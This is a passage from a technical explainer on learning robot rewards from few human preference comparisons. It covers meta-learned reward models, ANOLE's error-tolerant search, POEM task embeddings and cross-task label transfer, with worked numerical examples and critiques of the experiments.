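Hejna and Sadigh also compared learning from 200 answers with learning from 200 examples of success. The examples were used by recursive classification of examples (RCE), which learns from states that a successful robot would reach. Given states from an expert cheetah, RCE learned more slowly than the meta-learned model and ended up worse. Given random states with only the speed changed to the target, it failed completely, because the rest of the body was in the wrong position for running. In another task, where a dot had to get around a barrier to a goal, the meta-learned model almost matched SAC, while RCE could not handle the long route. This fits the earlier argument that comparisons suit goals that are difficult to show in a single state, although RCE, unlike the meta-learned model, had no pretraining on related tasks.

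### Answers from people

For the trials with people, Hejna and Sadigh reduced the number of comparisons to between 36 and 100. They added two simple tasks with hidden goals. In Point Mass, a dot moves across a square, and in Reacher, a jointed arm moves its tip to a point. They trained the reward models for these tasks on random movement toward other goals, 16 for Point Mass and 12 for Reacher, with 4,000 artificial comparisons for each.

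| Task | Questions per policy | Time until the last answer |
|---|---|---|
| Point Mass | 36 | 22 minutes |
| Reacher | 48 | 28 minutes |
| Closing a window | 64 | 45 minutes |
| Closing a door | 100 | About 1 hour |

One expert, who already knew both preference learning and the benchmarks, answered all the questions behind these figures. The expert trained four policies at once, two with each method, so the 45 minutes for the window task covered 256 questions. Across the four tasks, the expert spent roughly 9 to 11 seconds per question, including time waiting for the policies to train. Someone training a single policy would answer far fewer questions but would still have to wait.

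The meta-learned model did better than PEBBLE on both goal-reaching tasks. PEBBLE made some progress on the door task but failed completely on the window task. *Sample-Efficient Training for Robots*, a summary of the work, gives window success rates of 100% for the meta-learned model and 10% for PEBBLE, though it mistakenly describes the task as opening the window. These rates are rough because they come from only two policies per method, but the gap is large.

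On the two Meta-World tasks, the expert also skipped fewer questions and answered more accurately with the meta-learned model. After pretraining, the reward model gave higher rewards for contact with objects, so the arm soon produced behaviours that were easy to tell apart. Near the end of the window task, one question from the meta-learned model's run compared a closed window with one that was not closed, while a PEBBLE question from the same stage showed two arm positions that were hard to distinguish. A good prior can therefore improve the answers as well as reduce the number needed. On Reacher, which has no object to touch, the questions did not clearly differ in difficulty between the two methods.

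Three more people, all familiar with robot learning, then trained the Reacher arm. Including the expert, four users each answered 48 questions per method. The meta-learned model beat PEBBLE for every user. Its performance declined only when fewer than about 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward. Four users are too few to locate this threshold precisely, and none was typical of the people who would buy a household robot.

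A decline is easy to explain. If errors are random, an answer that is right with probability $p$ carries at most

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. At 75% accuracy this is 0.19 bits, so 48 answers carry about 9 bits between them. At 90% they would carry about 25. The fitting procedure probably makes matters worse. It aims to reproduce 95% of the answers, so when a quarter of them are wrong, the reward model has to learn most of the mistakes to reach its target.

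### Why people struggle with the most informative questions

Many of the errors come from how the program selects pairs for people to compare. It selects pairs on which its three reward networks disagree, and Hejna and Sadigh found that such pairs often look identical to people.

For example, suppose two clips differ only by a few millimetres in the height of the gripper. The networks receive that height as an exact number and may have learned different things about it. One predicts that the first clip's return is higher by 2, another that the returns are equal, and the third that the first clip's return is lower by 2. Their predicted probabilities that the first clip is preferred are 0.88, 0.5 and 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Each return is the sum of 25 rewards, which can range from −1 to 1, so a difference of only 0.08 per step creates a gap of 2.

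If the networks predict gaps of 4, 5 and 6 between a closed window and an open one, all three probabilities are at least 0.98 and their standard deviation is less than 0.01, so the program will ask about the gripper instead. It avoids questions that the networks can already answer, including many that a person would find easy.

An artificial labeller can answer the gripper question because it can detect a difference of a thousandth, but a person has to guess. The budgets of 200 to 2,500 comparisons are therefore optimistic for people answering the same questions.

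Hejna and Sadigh made three changes for their human users. They let people skip questions, drew half of the Meta-World questions at random, and trained the policy for longer between sessions so its behaviour would change more. Skipping avoids false information, but each skipped question still counted toward the budget. Random questions are often easier to answer, but using them gives up some of the benefit of choosing informative pairs.

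Another remedy is to tell people what to look for. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use a prior to focus comparisons on features that a person's earlier teaching left unclear, and explain those features with each question. In simulation with few queries, the prior improved on a standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8%. In a user study, the prior and the explanations each helped the program recover the intended reward, and they worked better together. An explanation could help people notice a difference in the gripper's height, if the difference is large enough to see.

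### From simulation to a Franka arm

The experiments on a physical robot, a Franka Panda arm, involved no human answers. Hejna and Sadigh trained the reward models and policies in simulation with an artificial labeller, then ran the finished policies on the arm. One task was to move the gripper to a hidden point, and the other was to push a block to a hidden point. The new-task budgets were 200 answers for reaching and 2,000 for pushing. These are the mean distances from the goal at the end, in metres:

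| Task and goal | Meta-learned model | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, goal 1 | 0.061 ± 0.041 | 0.105 ± 0.056 |
| Reaching, goal 2 | 0.056 ± 0.009 | 0.129 ± 0.067 |
| Pushing, goal 1 | 0.188 ± 0.175 | 0.280 ± 0.065 |
| Pushing, goal 2 | 0.056 ± 0.035 | 0.173 ± 0.097 |

The meta-learned model came closer in all four cases. But the researchers defined success as ending within 0.025 metres of the goal when reaching and 0.05 when pushing, and none of the model's average distances was that small. On average, the block ended almost four times its own width from the first pushing goal. The results varied widely and came from only four trained policies per reaching goal and two per pushing goal, each tried from four starting positions. The second pushing goal was easier for both methods, probably because the cameras located the block more accurately on that side of the table.

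This experiment shows that a policy trained on an adapted reward can work on a real arm, with some loss of precision. It doesn't test whether someone standing beside the robot could teach it. The pretraining was also specific to each task, with 75 goals for reaching and 16 for pushing, so the reward model only had to learn a new position.

### What the pretraining cost

The comparison with PEBBLE changes if it includes pretraining, which used 1.5 million artificial labels, 6,000 for each of 250 task variations. PEBBLE needed no such labels, and it didn't need the scripted policies used to record the pretraining clips. Those clips came from 13,000 episodes, most of which used scripted policies that could already perform some task.

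If the training labels require no human work, meta-learning reduces the number of human answers needed from the first new task onward. It also requires computing time, a simulator, and a reward function and scripted policy for every earlier task family. Meta-World supplies the simulator, reward functions and policies. For anyone starting without them, writing reward functions for ten earlier families would take more work than writing one for the new task, though the effort might be worthwhile for a company with hundreds of tasks to teach.

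If people have to provide the labels, the bill is much larger. At three to five seconds each, 1.5 million comparisons take 1,250 to 2,083 hours, or 31 to 52 forty-hour weeks for one person. The number of new tasks needed to repay them depends on how many answers each task saves:

| New task | Answers saved compared with PEBBLE | Tasks needed to repay 1.5 million labels |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a window or door | 3,800 | 395 |
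| Unlocking a door or pressing a button | 9,500 | 158 |
| Opening a drawer | 19,000 | 79 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 47,500 | 32 |

With an equal mix of the six test tasks, the model saves an average of about 15,500 answers per task and breaks even after 97 tasks, nearly twice as many as Meta-World contains. This assumes that PEBBLE needs all of its larger budget. If PEBBLE needed only half, the model would break even after about 200 tasks.

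However, 1.5 million labels may be far more than necessary. Hejna and Sadigh had no reason to use fewer, because a program did the labelling. If 100 comparisons per variation were enough, pretraining would take 25,000 labels, and two average tasks would save that many. The method's practical value for people without a simulator depends heavily on how many comparisons pretraining needs.

A later experiment suggests a limit to how far the pretraining data can shrink. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reran the method as a baseline, calling it PrefFew. For each Meta-World test task, they pretrained it on three other tasks with 100 human answers each, then gave it another 100 human answers on the test task. PrefFew did poorly on every task they tried, including two arm tasks from another simulator and a walking task.

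Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to too little pretraining data. They say the original method used roughly ten thousand labels across ten tasks, but it used about 1.5 million. Their Meta-World version therefore had one five-thousandth as many labels, and three task families instead of ten. Either reduction could have caused the failure. MAML can learn very little about how tasks differ from only three tasks, however many labels each one has, and 100 labels per task may not be enough to learn even one task's reward. The rerun doesn't contradict the original result, but it shows that 300 labels from three tasks are not an adequate substitute for the full pretraining set.

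In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection, that meta-learning and related approaches often assume reusable past feedback is available. Their own method starts from a single rough reward for the new task, and they test it against PEBBLE and two other methods that learn from comparisons on one task.

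## Inferring the task instead of retraining the reward

The cheetah tasks in the previous section differed only in target speed, yet adapting to a new speed meant changing more than 100,000 weights in each reward network. If the network had an input for the target speed, adapting would mean finding a single number. A second group of methods learns such an input during pretraining, called a task embedding. It is a short vector $z$ that represents a task, and the policy $\pi(a \mid s,z)$ receives it together with the state. The same weights can then make a simulated robot run forwards with one vector and backwards with another. On a new task, these methods keep the weights fixed and use the comparisons only to find a suitable vector.

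Inferring the task requires less information from the person's answers than retraining the reward. Retraining fits a function over every state and action, while a search only has to rule out members of a limited set, and ten correct answers can in principle distinguish 1,024 possibilities. The robot also needs no further practice, because pretraining has already produced a policy for every embedding. Choosing an embedding leaves the policy's weights unchanged, which avoids the hard optimisation that led Hejna and Sadigh to adapt the reward instead of the policy. However, the search can return only behaviour that the policy learned beforehand, whereas MAML's starting weights can move toward any reward the network can represent, given enough answers.

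### A policy that takes the task as an input

*Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEARL (probabilistic embeddings for actor-critic reinforcement learning), the design that ANOLE, the main method below, builds on. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a landmark and a frequent benchmark for other algorithms. A later method for transferring preferences between tasks is also called PEARL.

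PEARL learns about a new task from rewards, not comparisons. Besides the policy and critic of SAC, it trains an inference network that turns recent experience into a belief about $z$. The experience, or context $c$, is a set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward received and the next state. Every transition $c_n$ contributes its own Gaussian guess, and the belief is their product:

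$$q(z \mid c) \propto \prod_n \mathcal{N}\big(z;\ \mu(c_n),\ \sigma^2(c_n)\big).$$

The order of the transitions doesn't matter, and each one narrows the belief. If $z$ were a target speed, and two transitions gave guesses of 1.0 and 2.0 with standard deviations of 0.5, the combined belief would centre on 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.35. During pretraining, the critic's errors also train the inference network, so $z$ comes to hold whatever helps predict returns. A penalty keeps the belief close to a standard normal, which discourages $z$ from storing details irrelevant to the task.

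On a new task, the robot draws a vector from its belief and acts for a whole episode as if that vector were correct. It then updates the belief with the rewards it received and draws again. A robot looking for a hidden goal will walk to one plausible spot and, if the goal isn't there, try another, which is more useful than wandering near the start. On six simulated control benchmarks, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less pretraining experience than earlier methods.

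Like MAML for policies, however, the inference network needs rewards from the new task, which comparisons don't supply.

### Turning comparisons into a search

*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces Adaptation with Noisy OracLE (ANOLE), which keeps PEARL's conditioned policy but drops its inference network. The oracle is whoever answers the comparisons. During pretraining, ANOLE learns the policy together with the centre and spread of a separate Gaussian for each task in a five-dimensional embedding space. It trains the policy with SAC on the pretraining tasks' known rewards.

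ANOLE also trains a preference predictor, which takes two segments and an embedding $z$ and estimates which segment a person would prefer for the task it represents. The predictor uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but the learned score for each state and action, $g(s,a;z)$, also depends on the embedding. The predictor therefore amounts to a family of reward models, one for each value of $z$. Its training labels come from the known rewards of the pretraining tasks.

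When a new task arrives, the program does the following:

1. It draws a pool of candidate embeddings from the Gaussians of the pretraining tasks.
2. It picks a pair of stored segments and asks the person to compare them.
3. It checks, for each candidate, whether the predictor would have expected that answer. If not, the candidate's mismatch count goes up by one.
4. After the last question, it runs the policy with the candidate that has the fewest mismatches.

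In the window example from the first section, one candidate might produce the movement reward and another the contact reward. If the person prefers the clip in which the window closes to the clip of idle gripping, the contact candidate gets one mismatch, whether it gave that choice a probability of 0.08 or 0.49. This discards some information, but it also limits the damage from a mistaken answer. Under the cross-entropy loss, a mistaken answer pushes the weights hardest when it contradicts a confident prediction, while here it only adds one mismatch to the true candidate.

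### A guessing game with lies

If every answer were correct, the program could delete any candidate task that conflicted with an answer and choose questions that halve the pool. But a wrong answer, even to the first question, could make it delete the right task. Ren and colleagues treat this as a version of the Rényi-Ulam game, in which one player thinks of something, the other asks yes-or-no questions, and a limited number of the answers may be lies. In the version Stanisław Ulam made famous, the secret is a number between 1 and 1,000,000. Twenty questions are enough if every answer is true. Auletta, Negro and Parlati proved in *Solution of Ulam's Problem on Binary Search with Four Lies* that the minimum is 37 if up to four answers may be lies.

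In ANOLE, candidate tasks replace the numbers. Asking a person to compare two clips is equivalent to asking whether the actual task is one of the candidates for which the first clip is better.

The coding theorist Elwyn Berlekamp supplied the bookkeeping for such games in the 1960s. Suppose the program will ask $K$ questions and allow for at most $K_E$ wrong answers. A candidate with $e$ mismatches and $r$ questions still to come has the volume

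$$\text{vol}(z) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{K_E - e} \binom{r}{\ell}.$$

The volume of a candidate task $z$ is the number of ways the remaining answers could contain errors if $z$ were the right task. A candidate with more than $K_E$ mismatches has a volume of zero. Berlekamp's volume for the whole pool is the sum of its candidates' volumes, and it measures how much is still undecided.

Ren and colleagues used ten questions and allowed for up to two errors. Before the first question, a candidate's volume is $1 + 10 + 45 = 56$, which counts one way for every answer to be right, ten ways for one to be wrong and 45 ways for two to be wrong. After one question, the volume falls to $1 + 9 + 36 = 46$ for a candidate that agrees with the answer. For a candidate that disagrees, it falls to $1 + 9 = 10$, because only one more error is allowed.

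| Questions left | No mismatches | One mismatch | Two mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | – | – |
| 9 | 46 | 10 | – |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two volumes after the first question, 46 and 10, add up to the original 56. The same holds at every later step, so the choice of question affects only how evenly the total volume is divided between the two possible answers. Take a pool of 18 candidates, with a total volume of 1,008. If nine favour each clip, either answer leaves $9 \times 46 + 9 \times 10 = 504$. If 17 favour the first clip and one favours the second, an answer for the first leaves 792 and an answer for the second leaves 216. ANOLE chooses the pair whose worse outcome leaves the least volume, so it would choose the evenly split pair. It selects the best of 100 pairs drawn at random rather than examining every possible pair.

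Ten error-free answers could distinguish at most 1,024 candidates, because there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sequences of answers. When answers can be wrong, each candidate needs 56 of these sequences to itself, because any of the 56 could occur if it were the right task, and the program couldn't tell apart two candidates that shared a sequence. Since $1{,}024 / 56$ is about 18.3, no strategy can be guaranteed to separate more than 18 candidates. ANOLE uses this formula to set the size of its pool, so it searches among 18 candidates.

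Even 18 may be optimistic. Ellis, Ponomarenko and Yan point out in *The Rényi-Ulam Pathological Liar Game with a Fixed Number of Lies* that the questioner can't always split the volume evenly, for example when the number of candidates is odd. ANOLE is further limited because it can ask only about subsets that some pair of stored clips picks out, whereas a player of the guessing game may ask about any subset of the numbers.

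### Ten questions on six locomotion benchmarks

Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six benchmarks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with a two-legged cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". In two benchmarks, the robot had to run forwards or backwards. In the others, it had to match a target speed, run in a target direction or reach a target location. All of these tasks are variations within one family. An artificial labeller answered ten questions from the program, and 20% of its answers were flipped at random.

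The experiments compared ANOLE with four alternatives. Greedy binary search used the same embeddings and predictor as ANOLE, but when choosing questions it ignored any candidate task that conflicted with even one earlier answer. Another version asked about random pairs of clips. The last two kept PEARL's inference network but retrained it to read ordered pairs of clips instead of rewards. One of these was trained with errors added to its labels.

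ANOLE did clearly better than greedy and random questioning overall. Greedy search does worse because it needs about four halvings to reduce 18 candidates to one, and the chance that the first four answers are all correct is only 41%. After an early error, it chooses its remaining questions without regard to the right candidate. When the labeller made no errors, greedy search did as well as ANOLE, so Berlekamp's volume helps only when answers are unreliable. The two methods were also about equal with a labeller that erred mostly on close pairs, because the clips usually differed enough for errors to be rare.

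Even with random questions, mismatch counting beat both versions of PEARL. Ren and colleagues suggest that PEARL's inference network could not extract information about the task from binary answers. Both PEARL versions also asked about random pairs, so better questions can't explain the gap. However, PEARL's embeddings and policies came from a somewhat different pretraining procedure, which may account for part of it.

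The 20% error rate is higher than the method's design assumes. Ten answers will contain two errors on average, and about 32% of runs will have more. By the formula for noisy answers in the previous section, ten answers that are right 80% of the time carry at most 2.8 bits, while identifying one of 18 equally likely candidates takes 4.2 bits. ANOLE therefore can't reliably find the best candidate, but it can still do well because a candidate close to the best is often good enough. For example, an ant that runs 20 degrees off course makes 94% of the progress it would make in the right direction.

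In some of the benchmarks, the task is also very easy to infer. When the only possible tasks are moving forwards and moving backwards, one correct answer is enough to identify the task. If each question showed one clip of each direction, a simple majority of ten answers would be right about 98% of the time, despite the 20% error rate.

The trial with human answers used both forwards-or-backwards tasks and the task of running in a target direction, with 20 runs and 200 questions for each. The robots earned higher returns than with the 20% labeller. The error rate was 6.2%, at which about 98% of runs would stay within the two errors that ANOLE tolerates, if the errors were independent. But the participant saw each clip as a path on a flat plane, next to an arrow for the assigned goal, and did not have to judge a robot's gait. The trial therefore tested whether someone can read a diagram correctly,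 and its error rate is probably lower than it would be for people watching a robot arm and judging by their own wishes.

Ten questions take under a minute at three to five seconds each, and the robot can start the task immediately afterwards. Hejna and Sadigh's model needed about 100 comparisons for a new cheetah speed, and a policy then had to be trained from scratch. This isn't a controlled comparison, since ANOLE's policy had already been trained to run at many speeds, but it shows how much feedback and training can be saved when the new task is close to the old ones.

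### POEM: distances that predict preferences

ANOLE needs a separate network to connect embeddings with answers. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Adaptation from Human Feedback via Preference-Order-Preserving Task Embedding*, build the connection into the embedding space itself. Their method, POEM, arranges tasks so that the similarity of two embeddings reflects how well the behaviour for one task would satisfy a person who wanted the other. For any three tasks with embeddings $z_0$, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a similarity measure $S$, it aims for

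$$S(z_0,z_1) \ge S(z_0,z_2) \iff \tau_0(\pi_1^*) \succ \tau_0(\pi_2^*).$$

Here $\pi_i^*$ is the best policy for task $i$, $\tau_0(\pi)$ is the behaviour that policy $\pi$ produces in task 0, and $\succ$ is the preference of someone who wants task 0 done. For example, a person who wants a cheetah to run at 1.5 metres per second would rather see it run at 1 than at 3. The embedding for 1.5 must therefore be more similar to the embedding for 1 than to that for 3.

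During pretraining, an encoder maps each task's experience, including its rewards, to an embedding. Four losses shape the embeddings. The first keeps them close to a standard normal distribution, as in PEARL. The second trains them so that a network can reconstruct each task's reward from its embedding, and the third so that the policy performs well when given the embedding. The fourth enforces the order relation by using similarities in place of returns in the Bradley-Terry formula.

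The encoder needs rewards, so it can't process a new task. POEM keeps a set of candidate embeddings and, for each question, picks two so as to rule out as many candidates as possible whichever one wins. The person compares the behaviour that the policy produces under each, and POEM keeps the candidates that are more similar to the winner than to the loser. If similarity falls as the difference in speed grows, this becomes the halving search over speeds from the previous section, except that POEM has to learn from the pretraining tasks that speed is what matters.

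Its questions may be easier for people to answer than those selected by disagreement between reward networks, at least early on, because each clip shows a competent attempt at some task. Toward the end, the remaining candidates resemble one another, so the clips will too.

Xu and Zhu prove a result about how quickly the search closes in. Let $p_k(z_{\text{new}})$ be the probability density at the new task's embedding after $k$ answers, and let $\varepsilon$ bound the error in the answers. Then

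$$p_k(z_{\text{new}}) \ge \frac{p_0(z_{\text{new}})}{C_1\, 2^{-k} + C_2 \log\frac{1+2\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. With perfect answers, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the second term disappears, so each answer doubles the guaranteed density and the search converges on the right embedding. With any errors, the second term stays fixed while the first shrinks. The guarantee then levels off, and further questions barely improve it.

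The theorem assumes that the encoder maps tasks exactly to a standard normal distribution, that the order relation holds exactly, and that the policy is optimal for every embedding. Xu and Zhu prove that an order-preserving encoder exists, but training a network on a limited number of tasks may not produce one. The theorem also assumes that the new task has an embedding under which the policy performs it optimally, which is uncertain when the task is unfamiliar.

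The experiments covered target speeds for the cheetah and the ant, target directions for a simulated humanoid, and Meta-World's ML10, all with at most ten queries. Xu and Zhu report substantial improvements over the baselines. ML10 matters most because its five test tasks are new families. For ML10, they report accumulated reward, on a scale that ends at 400, rather than success rates. The newer Meta-World rewards reach 10 per time step, so a robot earning the maximum would collect 400 in 40 steps. Unless the rewards were rescaled or the episodes were very short, the robot probably wasn't completing most of the held-out tasks. The result suggests that ten comparisons can select a better policy from those available, which is a weaker achievement than performing a new kind of task.

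### When no embedding fits the task

Suppose ANOLE's pool holds 18 directions in which an ant can run, and the person wants the ant to stand still. If one clip shows the ant moving one metre north and another shows it moving three metres south, the person picks the first, which favours the northern candidates. If the next pair shows one metre south and three metres north, the person's choice favours the southern candidates and offsets the first answer. After ten such answers, no direction explains the person's choices well, but ANOLE still returns the direction with the fewest mismatches, so the ant runs.

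A high mismatch count could warn that a task is unfamiliar, but ten questions are too few for this to work. If the questions separated all 18 candidates perfectly, $18 \times 56 = 1{,}008$ of the 1,024 possible answer sequences would match some candidate with at most two errors. Random answers would then look like those of a slightly careless teacher of a familiar task 98% of the time. The pool of candidates is as large as ten questions allow, which leaves almost no answer sequences to indicate that the task isn't in it. With 20 questions and the same candidates, at most 0.4% of sequences would match one that closely. A program that needs to recognise unfamiliar tasks should therefore ask more questions than it needs to choose among familiar ones.

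POEM has a similar weakness. Its candidate set shrinks after every answer whether or not it ever contained the right task, so a narrow final set doesn't show that the search has found that task. How much harm this does depends on the task. If pretraining covered speeds up to 3 metres per second and the person wants 4, the answers will consistently favour faster clips and the search will end near 3, which is close enough to be useful. If the person wants the cheetah to run at 1.5 metres per second with its body low to the ground, and no pretraining task involved posture, the embedding can't represent the posture part of the request. Answers that depend on posture will then introduce errors into the estimate of speed, so the search may get the speed wrong too.

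More answers won't solve either problem, because the policy and the set of embeddings are fixed. This is the extreme form of prior bias, in which the unfamiliar task is excluded entirely. Meta-learned weights can also give a reward model a wrong starting point, but enough comparisons can move it away.

Widening the pool helps only if the policy can use the extra embeddings. Ren and colleagues deliberately keep the pool close to the pretraining tasks because the policy behaves unpredictably elsewhere. For instance, there is no particular reason to expect the average of the vectors for closing a drawer and pressing a button to make an arm pull a lever. Kim, Park and colleagues note in *Task-Aware Virtual Training* that methods of this type often struggle with tasks outside the training distribution, and they add artificial "virtual" tasks during pretraining to cover a wider range.

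Another remedy is to search first and then let the weights change. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, tested this with an embedding space learned from recorded movements that had no rewards attached. In their system, each vector corresponds to a reward that is a weighted sum of learned features. With the features fixed, finding the vector that best fits the comparisons is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The alternative starts from the same pretraining but adjusts the networks and the vector together. These are the average scores over four tasks for each simulated body, where a perfect score is about 1,000:

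| Simulated body | Search with fixed weights | Search and weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 663 | 847 |
| Point mass | 69 | 571 |

Changing the weights helped in all three cases, especially where the search alone had almost failed. Yang and colleagues think the search is weak because pretraining uses no information about the eventual task, which can leave the chosen vector far from the embeddings of the clips people compared. Some of the gain may come from further training the policy around the chosen vector rather than from better use of people's answers. The experiments used 2,000 comparisons per task. On the quadruped tasks, cutting this to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%, but 200 is still 20 times as many as ANOLE uses.

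## Rewards for a new task with no new comparisons

ANOLE needs about ten comparisons to choose among tasks that its robot has already practised. With a strong enough prior, a program can score behaviour on a new task without any new comparisons. It can copy old answers onto clips of the new task, or it can use a large model trained on videos of so many tasks that it can work out what to reward from a written instruction. Robot arms have learned with both methods. Instead of new comparisons, copying answers requires good recordings of the new task, and the large model requires an instruction that covers what the person cares about.

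### Carrying old answers across

Suppose a person has compared clips of an arm pressing a button, and the arm now has to open a window. Clips of the window task exist, but nobody has compared them. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) labels these clips by matching them to the old ones. Its central step is Cross-task Preference Alignment (CPA), a name that also distinguishes the method from the older PEARL of Rakelly and colleagues.

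The two tasks share the same actions, but the same gripper position can be useful in one and useless in the other. CPA therefore compares distances within each task rather than between tasks. If two button clips are far apart, the window clips matched to them should be far apart as well. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance measures how well two sets can be matched in this way. Let $x_1,\dots,x_M$ be the clips of the old task and $y_1,\dots,y_N$ those of the new one, and let $d_s$ and $d_t$ be the distances between two clips of the old and the new task. The program looks for the matrix $T$ that minimises

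$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'} \big( d_s(x_i,x_{i'}) - d_t(y_j,y_{j'}) \big)^2\, T_{ij}\, T_{i'j'}.$$

$T$ is the transport matrix, and its entry $T_{ij}$ is the weight of the match between $x_i$ and $y_j$. Every row has to sum to $1/M$ and every column to $1/N$, so the program cannot match all the new clips to one convenient old clip. The label for a new pair is then a weighted vote of the old labels:

$$z(y_j,y_{j'}) = \sum_i \sum_{i' \neq i} T_{ij}\, T_{i'j'}\, z(x_i,x_{i'}).$$

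Here $z$ is 1 if the first clip of the pair is better and 0 if the second is. The votes are small numbers, so the program rescales them to between 0 and 1 and then rounds each to 0 or 1.

### A two-by-two example

Let $x_1$ be a clip in which the arm presses the button and $x_2$ one in which it moves at random, so $z(x_1,x_2)=1$ and $z(x_2,x_1)=0$. There are also two window clips, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Suppose the program has found this transport matrix:

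| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (presses the button) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| $x_2$ (moves at random) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The vote for $y_1$ over $y_2$ is $0.4 \times 0.4 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0 = 0.16$. The vote for $y_2$ over $y_1$ is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0 = 0.01$. After rescaling and rounding, these become 1 and 0, so the program labels $y_1$ the better clip.

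Finding out that $x_1$ belongs with $y_1$ is harder, and two clips per task are not enough to do it. Suppose the button clips are 5 apart and the window clips are 4 apart. Matching $x_1$ fully to $y_1$ and $x_2$ to $y_2$ gives a total mismatch of 0.5, which is $(5-4)^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5$ counted twice because the pair appears in both orders. Swapping the window clips gives the same total, because the distance between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is the same in both directions, so the program could just as well label the clip in which the window stays shut as the preferred one.

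More clips help only if good and bad behaviour form different patterns. Liu and colleagues used four clips per task. In the Meta-World source tasks, two came from a skilled policy and two from random actions. For the new task, the program sorted the clips into two groups by similarity and drew two from each. For example, the skilled button clips might be 1 apart, the random ones 3 apart, and any skilled clip 5 from any random one. If the window clips have the same pattern, matching the skilled clips to the tighter group gives a mismatch of 0, and matching them to the looser group gives a mismatch of 1. CPA then matches the groups correctly, provided that successful attempts at opening a window also resemble one another more than failed ones do.

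The distances give little information about which clip is better within a group. Four clips make six pairs, four with a clip from each group and two with both clips from the same group. If CPA labelled the first four correctly and guessed the other two, it would be right 83% of the time on average.

### Learning a reward from unreliable labels

CPA's actual accuracy on Meta-World averaged 76.9%, so nearly a quarter of its labels were wrong. To limit the damage, Liu and colleagues have the reward model predict two numbers for each time step, a mean reward $\hat r_t$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t$ that represents its uncertainty. During training, the program draws random rewards $\beta_t = \hat r_t + \sigma_t \epsilon_t$, where $\epsilon_t$ comes from a standard normal distribution. It then minimises

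$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(\hat r) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{CE}}(\beta)\big] + \alpha \max\big(0,\ \eta - h\big), \qquad h = \tfrac12 \log(2\pi e \sigma^2).$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on comparisons. The first term applies it to the mean rewards and the second to the random ones, averaged over five draws. The weight $\lambda$ was usually 0.1. The last term penalises the model if $h$, the entropy of the predicted reward, falls below a set level $\eta$. Random rewards make the labels harder to predict, so without this penalty the network would shrink $\sigma$ toward zero and return to predicting fixed rewards.

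Random rewards reduce the influence of a label that contradicts the model. Suppose the mean returns of two clips differ by 3. Under the ordinary loss, a contradicting label produces a gradient on the returns about 20 times as large as an agreeing one does. If that difference varies across the random draws with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio in the second term drops to about 6.5. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the ratio for the two terms together is still about 17, so the reduction is modest. Still, adding uncertainty raised average success on Meta-World from 76.5% to 84.0%. It also helped when the researchers deliberately flipped 10% to 30% of correct labels.

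Liu and colleagues based their reward model on the Preference Transformer, a network in which the reward for one moment can depend on earlier moments. They trained the policy with implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm that learns from stored recordings without further practice by the robot.

### How well the copied labels worked

The tests covered four new tasks in Meta-World, each with two source tasks, and two tasks in Robomimic, another set of simulated arm tasks. The first results column is for an ordinary Preference Transformer trained on labels from an artificial labeller. Label accuracy is in brackets.

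| New task | True labels | CPA from pressing a button | CPA from closing a tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a window | 89.2% | 88.0% (87.0%) | 88.8% (87.0%) |
| Closing a door | 94.8% | 78.4% (78.0%) | 86.4% (72.0%) |
| Opening a drawer | 96.6% | 84.0% (76.6%) | 90.8% (77.0%) |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 86.0% | 80.0% (69.5%) | 75.2% (68.4%) |

| New task | True labels | CPA from fitting a square nut |
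|---|---|---|
| Moving a can | 35.6% | 34.8% (70.0%) |
| Lifting a cube | 68.8% | 74.4% (63.2%) |

Over the eight Meta-World pairs, CPA reached 84.0%, compared with 91.7% for the true labels. Over all ten pairs, the figures were 78.1% and 83.8%. A simpler program that matched clips by direct similarity between tasks reached only 38.1% on Meta-World, so comparing distances within each task made a large difference. The results varied a lot between runs. For closing a door with labels from the button task, the standard deviation over five runs was almost 30 percentage points.

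CPA needs few comparisons from the source task. Four source clips form only six pairs, and using 8 or 16 clips did not clearly improve results. Hejna and Sadigh's meta-learned model needed 1.5 million artificial comparisons, which Liu and colleagues consider impractical in many settings.

The recordings of the new task took much more effort to produce. For Meta-World, Liu and colleagues took them from runs of PEBBLE on the same task, with 2,000 artificial comparisons for the window and the door, 4,000 for the drawer and 8,000 for sweeping. CPA never saw the answers to these comparisons, but the recordings contained competent behaviour because PEBBLE had trained on them. For Robomimic, the recordings were 300 demonstrations per task by six people of varying skill. The experiments therefore show that CPA can reconstruct a useful reward from good recordings without labels, but not that a robot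 could learn a new task with neither labels nor good recordings.

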